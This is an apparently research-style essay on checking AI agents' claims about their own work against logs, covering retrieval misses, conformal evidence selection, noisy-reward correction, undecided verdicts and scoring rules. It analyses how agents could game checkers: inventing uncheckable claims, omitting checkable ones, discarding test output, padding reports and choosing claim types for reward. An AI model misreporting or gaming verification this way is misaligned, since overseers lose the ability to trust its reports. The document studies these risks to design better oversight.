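A search depth chosen from seeded claims is only an estimate, and picking the first depth that reaches the target recall biases it. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) studies the same problem in legal document review, where software ranks documents and people read them until a stopping rule is met. Reviewers often stop the first time recall on a random sample reaches the target. With a target of 50% and a sample of 10 relevant documents, the true recall at that point averages about 45%, because the rule tends to stop the review when the sample happens to overstate recall.

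Their alternative fixes in advance how many sampled documents the review must find. With $r$ relevant documents in the sample, a recall target $\tau$ and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the review stops at the $j$th one it finds, where $j$ is the smallest number for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \binom{r}{i}\,\tau^i (1-\tau)^{r-i} \ge 1-\alpha$$

Replace relevant documents with true claims, and the order of reading with search depth, and the rule applies to a checker. The table shows how many seeded claims a depth must cover to guarantee 80% recall with 95% confidence:

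| Seeded claims | Number whose evidence the search must find | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

With only 14 claims, the hardest one determines how deep the search must go. Lewis and colleagues found that, in one category of documents, the worst-case cost was 14 times higher with a sample of 14 than with a sample of 30. A developer who saves money by seeding fewer claims may therefore spend more on needlessly deep searches.

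*Conformal prediction* can give a similar guarantee when choosing which passages go into the packet. *TRAQ* (2023) used it in question answering to return a set of passages that contains the most relevant one with a chosen probability. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) builds separate sets of evidence for and against each claim.

A model scores how strongly each passage supports the claim. For each calibration claim, the method records the score of the highest-scoring passage that annotators marked as proof. It then sets a cut-off that a chosen share of these scores reach, such as 90%, with a small correction for the sample size. For a new claim, the packet includes every passage at or above the cut-off. If the new claims are *exchangeable* with the calibration claims, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix, the packet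 contains at least one proof for at least 90% of them.

On VitaminC, a dataset that pairs claims with different revisions of Wikipedia, 92.1% of the packets contained supporting evidence at the 90% target, and the average packet had 3.3 passages. Only 45.7% contained all the supporting passages, but a stricter version of the method raised that to 91.6% and the average packet to 8.3 passages. Jenkins and Cardei score each passage separately and don't model claims that can be proved only by combining several passages, so their method would need further work to handle "after the last edit". Tighter targets also make packets longer, and *CONFLARE* (2024) warns that longer packets may exceed the input limit of the model that reads them.

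The guarantee applies only when the evidence is in the candidate pool. In a small trial with a live search, Jenkins and Cardei found no supporting passage in the pool for 176 of 194 claims. The method included a supporting passage for 17 of the other 18, as guaranteed. It also labelled as supported 54.5% of the claims without supporting evidence. Most claims in the trial were remarks about missing context, so these rates may not carry over to agent reports. Still, the selection step could not make up for a failed search.

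Another way to secure a guarantee is to delete doubtful claims, as *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does with a model's answers. In its reference experiment, the share of answers with every claim supported rose from 62% to 90% at the 90% target, while the filter kept 41% of the claims. At the 95% target, it kept 11%. A filter on agent reports could meet its target while removing much of what the reader needs to know.

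#### When training changes the agent's wording

Exchangeability is the assumption that training is most likely to break. A developer might seed claims in the style of today's agent, such as "all 212 tests passed", and find a miss rate of 8%. After more training, the agent might write "validation is green" instead. If the search misses the evidence for 30% of these new claims, a claim marked "not found" has a 75% chance of being true, but the old calibration still gives 44%. The seeded claims wouldn't reveal this change, because their wording is fixed.

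If training instead steers the agent towards claims that are easy to confirm, the old calibration will overstate the miss rate.

Jenkins and Cardei show how sensitive coverage is to a change in claims, although they did not train an agent. With a 90% target, a cut-off calibrated on FEVER covered only 77.9% of VitaminC claims. It covered only 83.3% of other FEVER claims, apparently because claims about different Wikipedia pages behaved differently. Separate cut-offs for groups of pages raised coverage of the FEVER claims to 86.9%, but the researchers chose this fix after seeing the problem.

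A developer should write new seeded claims in the style of each new version of the agent and recalibrate each claim type separately. The developer still needs to audit the agent's actual claims, because a person imitating its style may miss the wording that causes trouble.

### Correcting the reward for known errors

If misses remain, a developer can try to allow for them in the training reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, do this for mathematics, where a rule-based checker may reject "12/36" because the answer key says "1/3". A small language model hears appeals on a random tenth of the rejected answers. Let $A$ be the number of answers the checker accepted, $O$ the number of rejections overturned on appeal and $q$ the share of rejections appealed. Leaving out a tiny constant, the estimated share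 of correct answers that the checker rejects is

$$\hat{\delta}_{FN} = \frac{O/q}{O/q + A}$$

Suppose the checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400. If 12 of 40 appeals succeed, about 120 of the 400 rejected answers were correct. The estimated miss rate is then $120/720$, or 17%. This assumes that the accepted answers were correct and that the appeals model makes no mistakes.

The researchers use the estimate in one of two corrections. The *backward correction* replaces the observed reward $\tilde{R}$, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, with

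$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - \delta_{FP}}{1 - \delta_{FN} - \delta_{FP}}$$

where $\delta_{FP}$ is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. On average, this gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *forward correction* needs only $\delta_{FN}$. It multiplies each answer's contribution to the policy gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, by

$$w = \begin{cases} \delta_{FN} & \text{if the checker accepts the answer} \\ \delta_{FN} - 1 & \text{if it rejects the answer} \end{cases}$$

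These weights average zero for correct answers and $-(1-\delta_{FN}-\delta_{FP})$ for wrong answers, so training works, on average, by making wrong answers less likely.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Before training | Rule-based reward | Reward from the appeals model alone | Rules plus appeals | Appeals plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
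| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Overturning rejections without the forward correction did worse than the rule-based reward on three of the four models. Having a second model recheck rejected answers can therefore make a reward worse, possibly because that model also accepts wrong answers. With the forward correction, every model scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than it did with the rule-based reward.

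The reason the correction helped is less clear. The paper's equations show that if error rates are constant, the uncorrected reward already pushes training in the right direction on average, only more weakly, which agrees with the analysis by Rad and colleagues. GRPO's usual normalization of rewards within each group would cancel the correction, so Cai and colleagues leave that step out. Some of the gain may come from omitting normalization rather than from using the estimated error rate.

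#### What would have to hold for reports

The basic theory, like that of Rad and colleagues, assumes a constant rate of false rejections. Cai and colleagues also tested a case where the checker rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from accuracy whether the model abandoned the formats that the checker often rejected, which is the main concern for reports.

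Using a single average miss rate for all claims would still leave agents with an incentive to be vague. For an accurate claim with miss rate $m$, the forward weight averages $\hat{\delta}_{FN} - m$. The previous section used miss rates of 30% for precise claims and 5% for vague ones. If $\hat{\delta}_{FN}$ is set to their average, 17.5%, the weight averages −0.125 for accurate precise claims and +0.125 for accurate vague ones. The difference is 0.25, the same as without any correction.

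The backward correction could remove the difference if it used a separate miss rate for each type of claim. If the checker accepts 5% of false claims of either type, the reward would be 1.46 for a precise claim judged supported and 1.06 for a vague one, with slightly negative rewards for claims judged unsupported. The average reward for an accurate claim of either type would then be 1.

For this to work, the checker has to assign the claim types, because an agent that could choose them would pick the type with the highest reward. Miss rates also have to be similar within each type. If one phrasing of a precise claim is easier to confirm than another, training will still favour it. The corrected rewards also vary more as the miss rate rises. At the 56% miss rate for "every file" in the earlier example, a supported claim would receive a reward of 2.44, so a few lucky searches could dominate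 a training step.

Appeals would also have to include a new search. In mathematics, the second model can usually spot an unfair rejection from the problem and the whole answer. For a report claim, a second judge who reads the same packet will find the same evidence missing. As with capture-recapture, the estimated miss rate will be too low if neither search can reach some of the evidence, and the claims that rely on that evidence are the ones that most need correcting.

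## Giving undecided claims a verdict of their own

Correcting a reward for missed evidence only works if the developer knows how often the search misses evidence. A checker can avoid some of that guesswork by claiming less. So far, an "unsupported" verdict could mean either that the search should have found evidence and didn't, which is a reason to doubt the claim, or that the checker couldn't tell. A more careful checker marks the claim *contradicted* in the first case and *undecided* in the second.

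### When "not found" counts against a claim

A failed search is good evidence against a claim only if the claimed action would have left a record, the log contains every record of that kind for the relevant period, and the search covered all of them.

A coding agent can run tests only through a tool call, so if its claim "I ran the test suite" is true, a record must exist. If the log covers every tool call, including those of subagents, a program can list the commands and check whether any could have started the tests, opening scripts where necessary. If none could have, the claim is contradicted. If a subagent's session is missing or a script no longer exists, the claim is undecided.

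The claim "I considered two designs", by contrast, stays undecided however thorough the search is. An agent can weigh two designs in its reasoning without calling any tool, so the absence of a tool call doesn't show whether it did. Even if the log includes the reasoning, the checker doesn't accept the agent's own words as proof. "I benchmarked two designs" would be checkable, because benchmarks leave commands and results.

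Some verifiers already limit what they infer from an absence. Sauron can establish that the agent never called a named tool, but Sanayei and colleagues don't treat this as proof of a broader claim about behaviour, such as that the agent never misused its memory. In the Agent-as-a-Verifier experiments, Sun and colleagues list the folders they captured from the agent's machine. If a file lies outside those folders, its absence from the capture proves nothing.

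A checker can also go wrong by looking for one record when the action could have left another. One Agent-as-a-Verifier task required a specific version of a software library. In a run that passed the benchmark's own test, a corrupted log entry had replaced the output that would have shown the version number. With GPT-5.6 Luna in every role, the verifier looked for a tool result showing the number, found none and marked the run refuted. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the verifier's reviewing step flagged that the agent's successful use of the installed library could also establish the version. The revised check found that evidence, and the verdict changed to verified.

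### Supported, ruled out or unknown

Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, gives a formal version of this reasoning. The paper asks whether the records of a run show that a group of agents broke one of its rules, for example by counting two copies of a news story as independent sources. The same definition works for a report claim. Let $E$ be the available records and $W(E)$ the set of all complete runs that could have produced them. Let $p(w)$ be 1 if the claim is true in run $w$ and 0 if it is false. The verdict is then

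$$d(E) = \begin{cases} \text{supported} & \text{if } p(w) = 1 \text{ for every } w \in W(E) \\ \text{ruled out} & \text{if } p(w) = 0 \text{ for every } w \in W(E) \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent may claim that all the tests passed after its last edit. If the log shows `212 passed` after that edit, the claim is true in every run that fits the records, so it is supported. If the log shows three failures and no later test run, the claim is ruled out. If the log contains the command `pytest -q` but not its output, the records fit both a run in which the tests passed and one in which they failed, so the verdict is unknown.

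Every run that fits the full records still fits after some records are removed, and other runs may then fit too. A supported claim can therefore become unknown, but it can't become ruled out, because it is still true in the runs that fit the full records.

This result applies directly to retrieval misses, because the search leaves most of the log out of the packet. A judge that follows the rule may answer "unknown" to an accurate claim whose evidence is missing, but it will never contradict the claim.

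The guarantee holds only if whoever removes records also withdraws any assurance that the remaining ones are complete. If a subagent ran the tests and its session is missing, but the checker still treats the log as complete, the checker will conclude that no tests ran and contradict an accurate claim. The records must also be genuine. Han's procedure first looks for records that conflict with each other or belong to the wrong source. If it finds any, it reports an invalid measurement instead of a verdict.

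Taken literally, the rule would leave almost everything unknown, since a program can print `212 passed` without running any tests. Han deals with this by specifying in advance which records count as settling each question. For a claim about tests, that might be the output of a recognized test runner started from the project's top folder. The implementation then checks for those records instead of listing every possible run.

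### A signed log can still be incomplete

Neither a signature nor a *hash chain* proves that a log is complete. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the link to the next. If an agent sends an email and the logger never writes an entry for it, every link and signature will still be valid.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore separates a log's *integrity*, meaning that nobody has altered its entries, from its *completeness*. Under stated assumptions, the paper proves that integrity alone can't support a claim about every action an agent took. The auditor needs a second record that the agent doesn't write and in which every relevant action must appear. To test integrity, the auditor should compare the log's chain with a checkpoint held by another party, because someone who controls both the log and its keys could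 rebuild the chain.

In the paper's worked example, a firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before its agent sends it. An authorization server records the approvals, and a mail gateway records the deliveries. The firm claims that every such email in March complied. For one delivered email, the server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no approval, so that email broke the policy and contradicts the claim. Another email also has no approval on record, but the server lost its log for that hour in a storage migration. The verdict on that email is undecidable because the lost log could have contained an approval.

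A developer of coding agents could create a second record by having the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works, log every program that starts. If the sandbox recorded a `pytest` process that is missing from the agent's log, the checker could detect that the agent's log has a gap.

### How five verifiers treat unresolved claims

#### Sauron: unresolved means unmet

Sauron's instructions don't let the investigating model abstain. If it can't verify a criterion, it has to mark the criterion unmet, flag the evidence as missing and write a note for human reviewers. When the budget runs out, the model gets one more turn to decide from the evidence it has already verified, and any criterion still undecided is marked unmet. Sanayei and colleagues call this a conservative default and acknowledge that running out of budget doesn't establish a violation.

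The default verdict rarely mattered in the short runs of Sauron's error review, where exhausted budgets explained only two of Sauron's disagreements with people. It could affect many more claims in a log of thousands of events.

#### VeriCUA: abstention that the scoring counts as failure

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind Agent-as-a-Verifier) checks agents that operate phones and computers. When it can inspect the machine after a run, it marks a requirement as met after one confirmation from a lasting source, such as a saved file or a database. It can use the agent's completion message to decide where to look, but not as confirmation. To mark a requirement as unmet, it needs two refutations from separate checks. A file search that finds nothing counts only as weak evidence.

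Everything else is unknown. The run succeeds if all mandatory requirements are met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise VeriCUA abstains. Its benchmark scores, however, count an abstention as a failure. The last two columns below are not published figures but follow from the published ones, so they are approximate:

| Environment | Runs decided | Accuracy on decided runs | Accuracy with abstentions counted as failures | Undecided runs that had succeeded | All runs that had succeeded |
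|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 82% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 30% | just over 40% |
| OSWorld | 78% | 88.7% | 79.5% | 53% | 45% |
| ScienceBoard | 70% | 91.6% | 86.4% | 26% | 24% |

In two of the three environments, undecided runs succeeded slightly more often than runs in general, so an abstention was poor evidence of failure. In each environment, roughly four fifths or more of the successful runs that VeriCUA rejected were rejected because abstentions were counted as failures.

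Sun and colleagues argue that the conservative policy is suited to selecting successful runs for training data. That seems reasonable if a rejected run is just discarded, but in reinforcement learning the same label would make the agent less likely to repeat what it did.

Looking at a different kind of evidence reduced abstentions. In a separate test on AndroidWorld, the researchers combined several passes over the same runs, then added one that could inspect screenshots. This raised both the decision rate and the agreement with the benchmark's labels to 87%. When only a recording is available, VeriCUA doesn't abstain. Instead, it falls back on a quick judgment made before the investigation. It did this for 23% of the recorded WebArena runs.

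#### ClaimReceipt: "inconclusive" when the records can't settle the claim

*ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) verifies the reported results of agent experiments, using simulated sales between buyers and sellers. Each claim receives "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive". The paper calls a set of records *sufficient* for a claim if any two runs that leave the same records also give the claim the same truth value. With sufficient records, Han's rule would never return "unknown". If required evidence is missing, the verifier may not use the experimenter's reported number instead.

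In a comparison of record types, neither a transcript with the final outcome nor a generic signed receipt settled any of 12 claims. The full ClaimReceipt record, which was designed around these claims, settled all 12.

Zhu and Chang then applied the verifier to 1,392 records from six earlier batches of transactions, asking four questions about each batch. Of the 24 verdicts, 12 were inconclusive, and for ten of those, the batch had no specified test that could answer the question. The verifier matched all five earlier human verdicts, detected all 11 planted faults and raised no false alarms on eight harmless changes. These numbers are small, and the researchers note that a verifier that gave each question the same answer for every batch could also match the five human verdicts.

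ClaimReceipt can also detect missing runs. In a further test, the researchers signed a list of 30 planned transactions before any started. When they withheld the final record of one transaction, the verdict on completeness became inconclusive. Without the list, the other 29 records could have looked like the whole experiment.

#### VeriHarness and Agent-as-a-Verifier: keeping open questions visible

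In *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempts the same task ten times. The same model then compares the results, checks their claims against the source files, and selects and revises one result. Claims that the evidence doesn't settle stay on a list in the verification record, and the finished document presents both readings where its format allows.

With Claude Opus 4.8, this procedure scored 6.4 points higher than a single attempt, averaged over five benchmarks. The gain with Gemini 3.5 Flash was almost the same, at 6.2 points. Agreement between attempts can't replace evidence, since 34% of the values that all ten attempts shared on one benchmark were wrong.

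Agent-as-a-Verifier distinguishes two kinds of undecided result. "Partial" means every check that ran succeeded, but at least one could not be run. "Unverified" covers most other unresolved cases, such as a check that crashed. A verdict on the finished work is also "unverified" if the evidence comes only from the log and not from the delivered files.

Sun and colleagues used these verdicts to choose among five attempts at each of 89 programming tasks. At least one attempt succeeded on 86 tasks, and a successful attempt ranked first, or tied for first, on 80 of them. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, this happened 30 times, compared with 24 for a verifier that used the same model to give scores. In two of the six misses, the decisive check couldn't run, so every attempt was unverified and the ranking had to rely on a cruder measure.

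They also connected the verifier to an agent while it was working:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the verifier | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, subset | 50 | 37 | 45 |

On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, an agent that tried to stop without a certificate had to continue working, up to three times per final claim. An unresolved result therefore led to more work rather than a lower score. This increased the running time about tenfold.

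None of these studies isolates the effect of a separate verdict for undecided claims. The verifiers also differ in their models, tasks and searches, so their results can't show which treatment of undecided claims is best.

### Can models recognise insufficient evidence?

A separate verdict helps only if the judge uses it in the right cases. The formal rule suggests two tests. The verdict should become "unknown" when a developer removes the decisive record, and stay the same when the developer removes only irrelevant records.

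Han ran both tests on a language model whose prompt stated what evidence each verdict required. The model answered "unknown" when the decisive record was missing. When only irrelevant records were missing, it kept its conclusion in all 287 valid pairs from the paper's own benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 pairs from a workflow that other people had developed. Han treats this as a sign that success on one system may not transfer to another. The tasks also differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

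With the same records, a generic prompt often led the model to claim more certainty than the evidence justified, while prompts that stated the evidence requirements largely avoided this. A developer can easily copy that part of the method by telling the judge what would prove each type of claim.

Earlier sections described the opposite error, in which judges decline to decide even when the packet contains complete evidence. A developer can test for both errors by running each seeded claim with the full packet, then with the proof removed, then with some unrelated passages removed instead.

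A stronger model may also help. In another run of the library task described above, the agent delivered the wrong document. GPT-5.6 Luna treated the agent's own calculation as proof and marked the result verified. GPT-5.6 Terra confirmed only what the log and the file contained, and returned "partial". But both models wrongly verified a database repair by using the agent's repaired database as the standard, and both refuted a successful video program because they read one requirement too literally. Sun and colleagues selected these cases from known errors, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

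### What the reward for an undecided claim teaches

Training turns every verdict into a number, so the developer has to decide how to score an undecided claim. In the earlier ten-claim report, the checker supports seven claims but can't settle the three about the final test run. Suppose a supported claim earns 1 point, a contradicted claim loses 3, and the score is the total divided by the number of claims counted.

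The table compares four ways of treating undecided claims. The dishonest agent skipped the tests and invented the same three claims. For the last row, we assume that a check that takes more work finds the test run if it exists and otherwise establishes that it never happened.

| Treatment of undecided claims | Honest report, evidence missed | Three claims left out | Three claims invented |
|---|---|---|---|
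| Penalty of 1 point each | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Zero points, still counted | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Removed from the denominator | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Referred to a costlier check | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

Penalizing undecided claims trains the agent to leave out claims that the checker may not be able to settle, which is the omission problem from the section on training. Giving them zero points has the same effect, but weaker, because an undecided claim still lowers the average. Excluding undecided claims from the average removes the pressure to omit them, but then the agent loses nothing by inventing a claim that the checker can't settle.

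Only referral separates the honest report from the dishonest one. The second search described earlier is one form of referral, but it won't settle every claim. If it found the test run 60% of the time, the honest report would average 0.88 if the remaining undecided claims earned zero, and would still earn 1.0 if they were removed from the denominator. Referral therefore reduces the number of undecided claims, but the developer must still choose between these two ways of scoring the rest.

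Even with perfect referral, the agent that leaves out the test claims scores as well as the honest one. Adding up the points instead of averaging them would give the honest report 10 points, the shortened one 7 and the invented one −2. But a total also rewards agents for adding filler, as the training section showed.

### Does neutral treatment reward claims that nobody can check?

The main objection to removing undecided claims from the score is that an agent can protect its score by making claims that no record could settle. For example, "I carefully reviewed the error handling" sounds useful and is almost impossible to contradict.

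How serious this is depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a report already has seven supported claims and the agent considers adding a checkable one that has a 95% chance of being supported and a 5% chance of being contradicted. If the points are averaged, adding it lowers the expected score from 1.0 to 0.975, while an uncheckable claim would leave the score at 1.0. The agent has no reason to add the checkable claim, because the score would fall if it were contradicted and wouldn't rise if it were supported. If the points are added up instead, the checkable claim earns 0.8 on average and the uncheckable one earns nothing, so the agent has a reason to be specific. It would still prefer the uncheckable version of any claim it thought was less than 75% likely to be true.

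An agent could also make a claim undecidable by discarding evidence. If it runs the tests and throws away the output, the log shows the command but not the result.

#### A cap on undecided claims

A developer could allow two undecided claims in ten without penalty and penalise any beyond that. This limits the share of uncheckable statements in a report, but it can also penalise an honest agent for a single retrieval miss. If retrieval missed the one tool result behind the three test claims, the report would exceed the cap. An agent could also get around a percentage cap by padding its report. If three of its ten claims were undecided, adding five filler claims would lower the share from 30% to 20%.

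#### Required coverage of key facts

The developer can instead list the facts that every report must contain, such as which tests ran, when they ran and how many passed. The score is then the points earned on these facts divided by the number of facts listed, so neither a missing fact nor filler adds to it. If the ten claims in the example were all required, a report that left out the three about the tests would score 0.7 instead of 1.0. An honest report whose evidence the search missed would also score 0.7, rising to 1.0 if a referral then found the test run. The agent would gain nothing by omitting the claims or throwing away the test output.

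The list has to come from a source other than the agent. In Agent-as-a-Verifier, the model that writes the acceptance requirements is given the task and some information about the starting files, but not the agent's work or report. The agent therefore can't lower the standard by describing an easier goal. An honest agent still loses points whenever a search misses evidence for a required fact, so the developer should use exact lookups for these facts wherever possible.

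#### Random full audits

An invented claim may earn nothing from the checker and still impress a person or model that grades the whole report. Suppose that is worth $g$ points. If the developer audits a random share $q$ of undecided claims, an audit exposes an invented one with probability $a$, and exposure costs $F$ points, then inventing the claim doesn't pay when

$$q\,a\,F > g$$

With $g = 0.5$, $a = 0.8$ and $F = 3$, the developer has to audit more than 21% of undecided claims. Raising the penalty for exposure to 10 points lowers the threshold to just over 6%, but also makes any mistaken contradiction more harmful.

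Audits can't deter false claims such as "I considered two designs", because there is no record for the auditor to find, so $a$ is close to zero. The simplest solution is to leave these claims unscored and label them in the report as the agent's own account. More generally, the checker should record why a claim is undecided, because each reason calls for a different response: labeling a claim that would leave no record, repairing the recorder if the log has a gap, and referring the claim if the search is unfinished.

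#### Which replies have been tested

The evidence from training is limited. Li, Wang and colleagues used a checklist reward that was a form of required coverage for factual answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues tested appeals, which are close to referral, in mathematics.

Sauron, VeriCUA and Agent-as-a-Verifier all check agents against requirements that don't come from the agent's report, but their experiments measure how well they judge or guide runs, not what an agent would learn from their verdicts. Sanayei and colleagues leave using Sauron as a training reward to future work, and Gupta and Joshi's survey found no training studies of agentic verification. The case for caps and random audits of agent reports therefore rests on calculations like those above.
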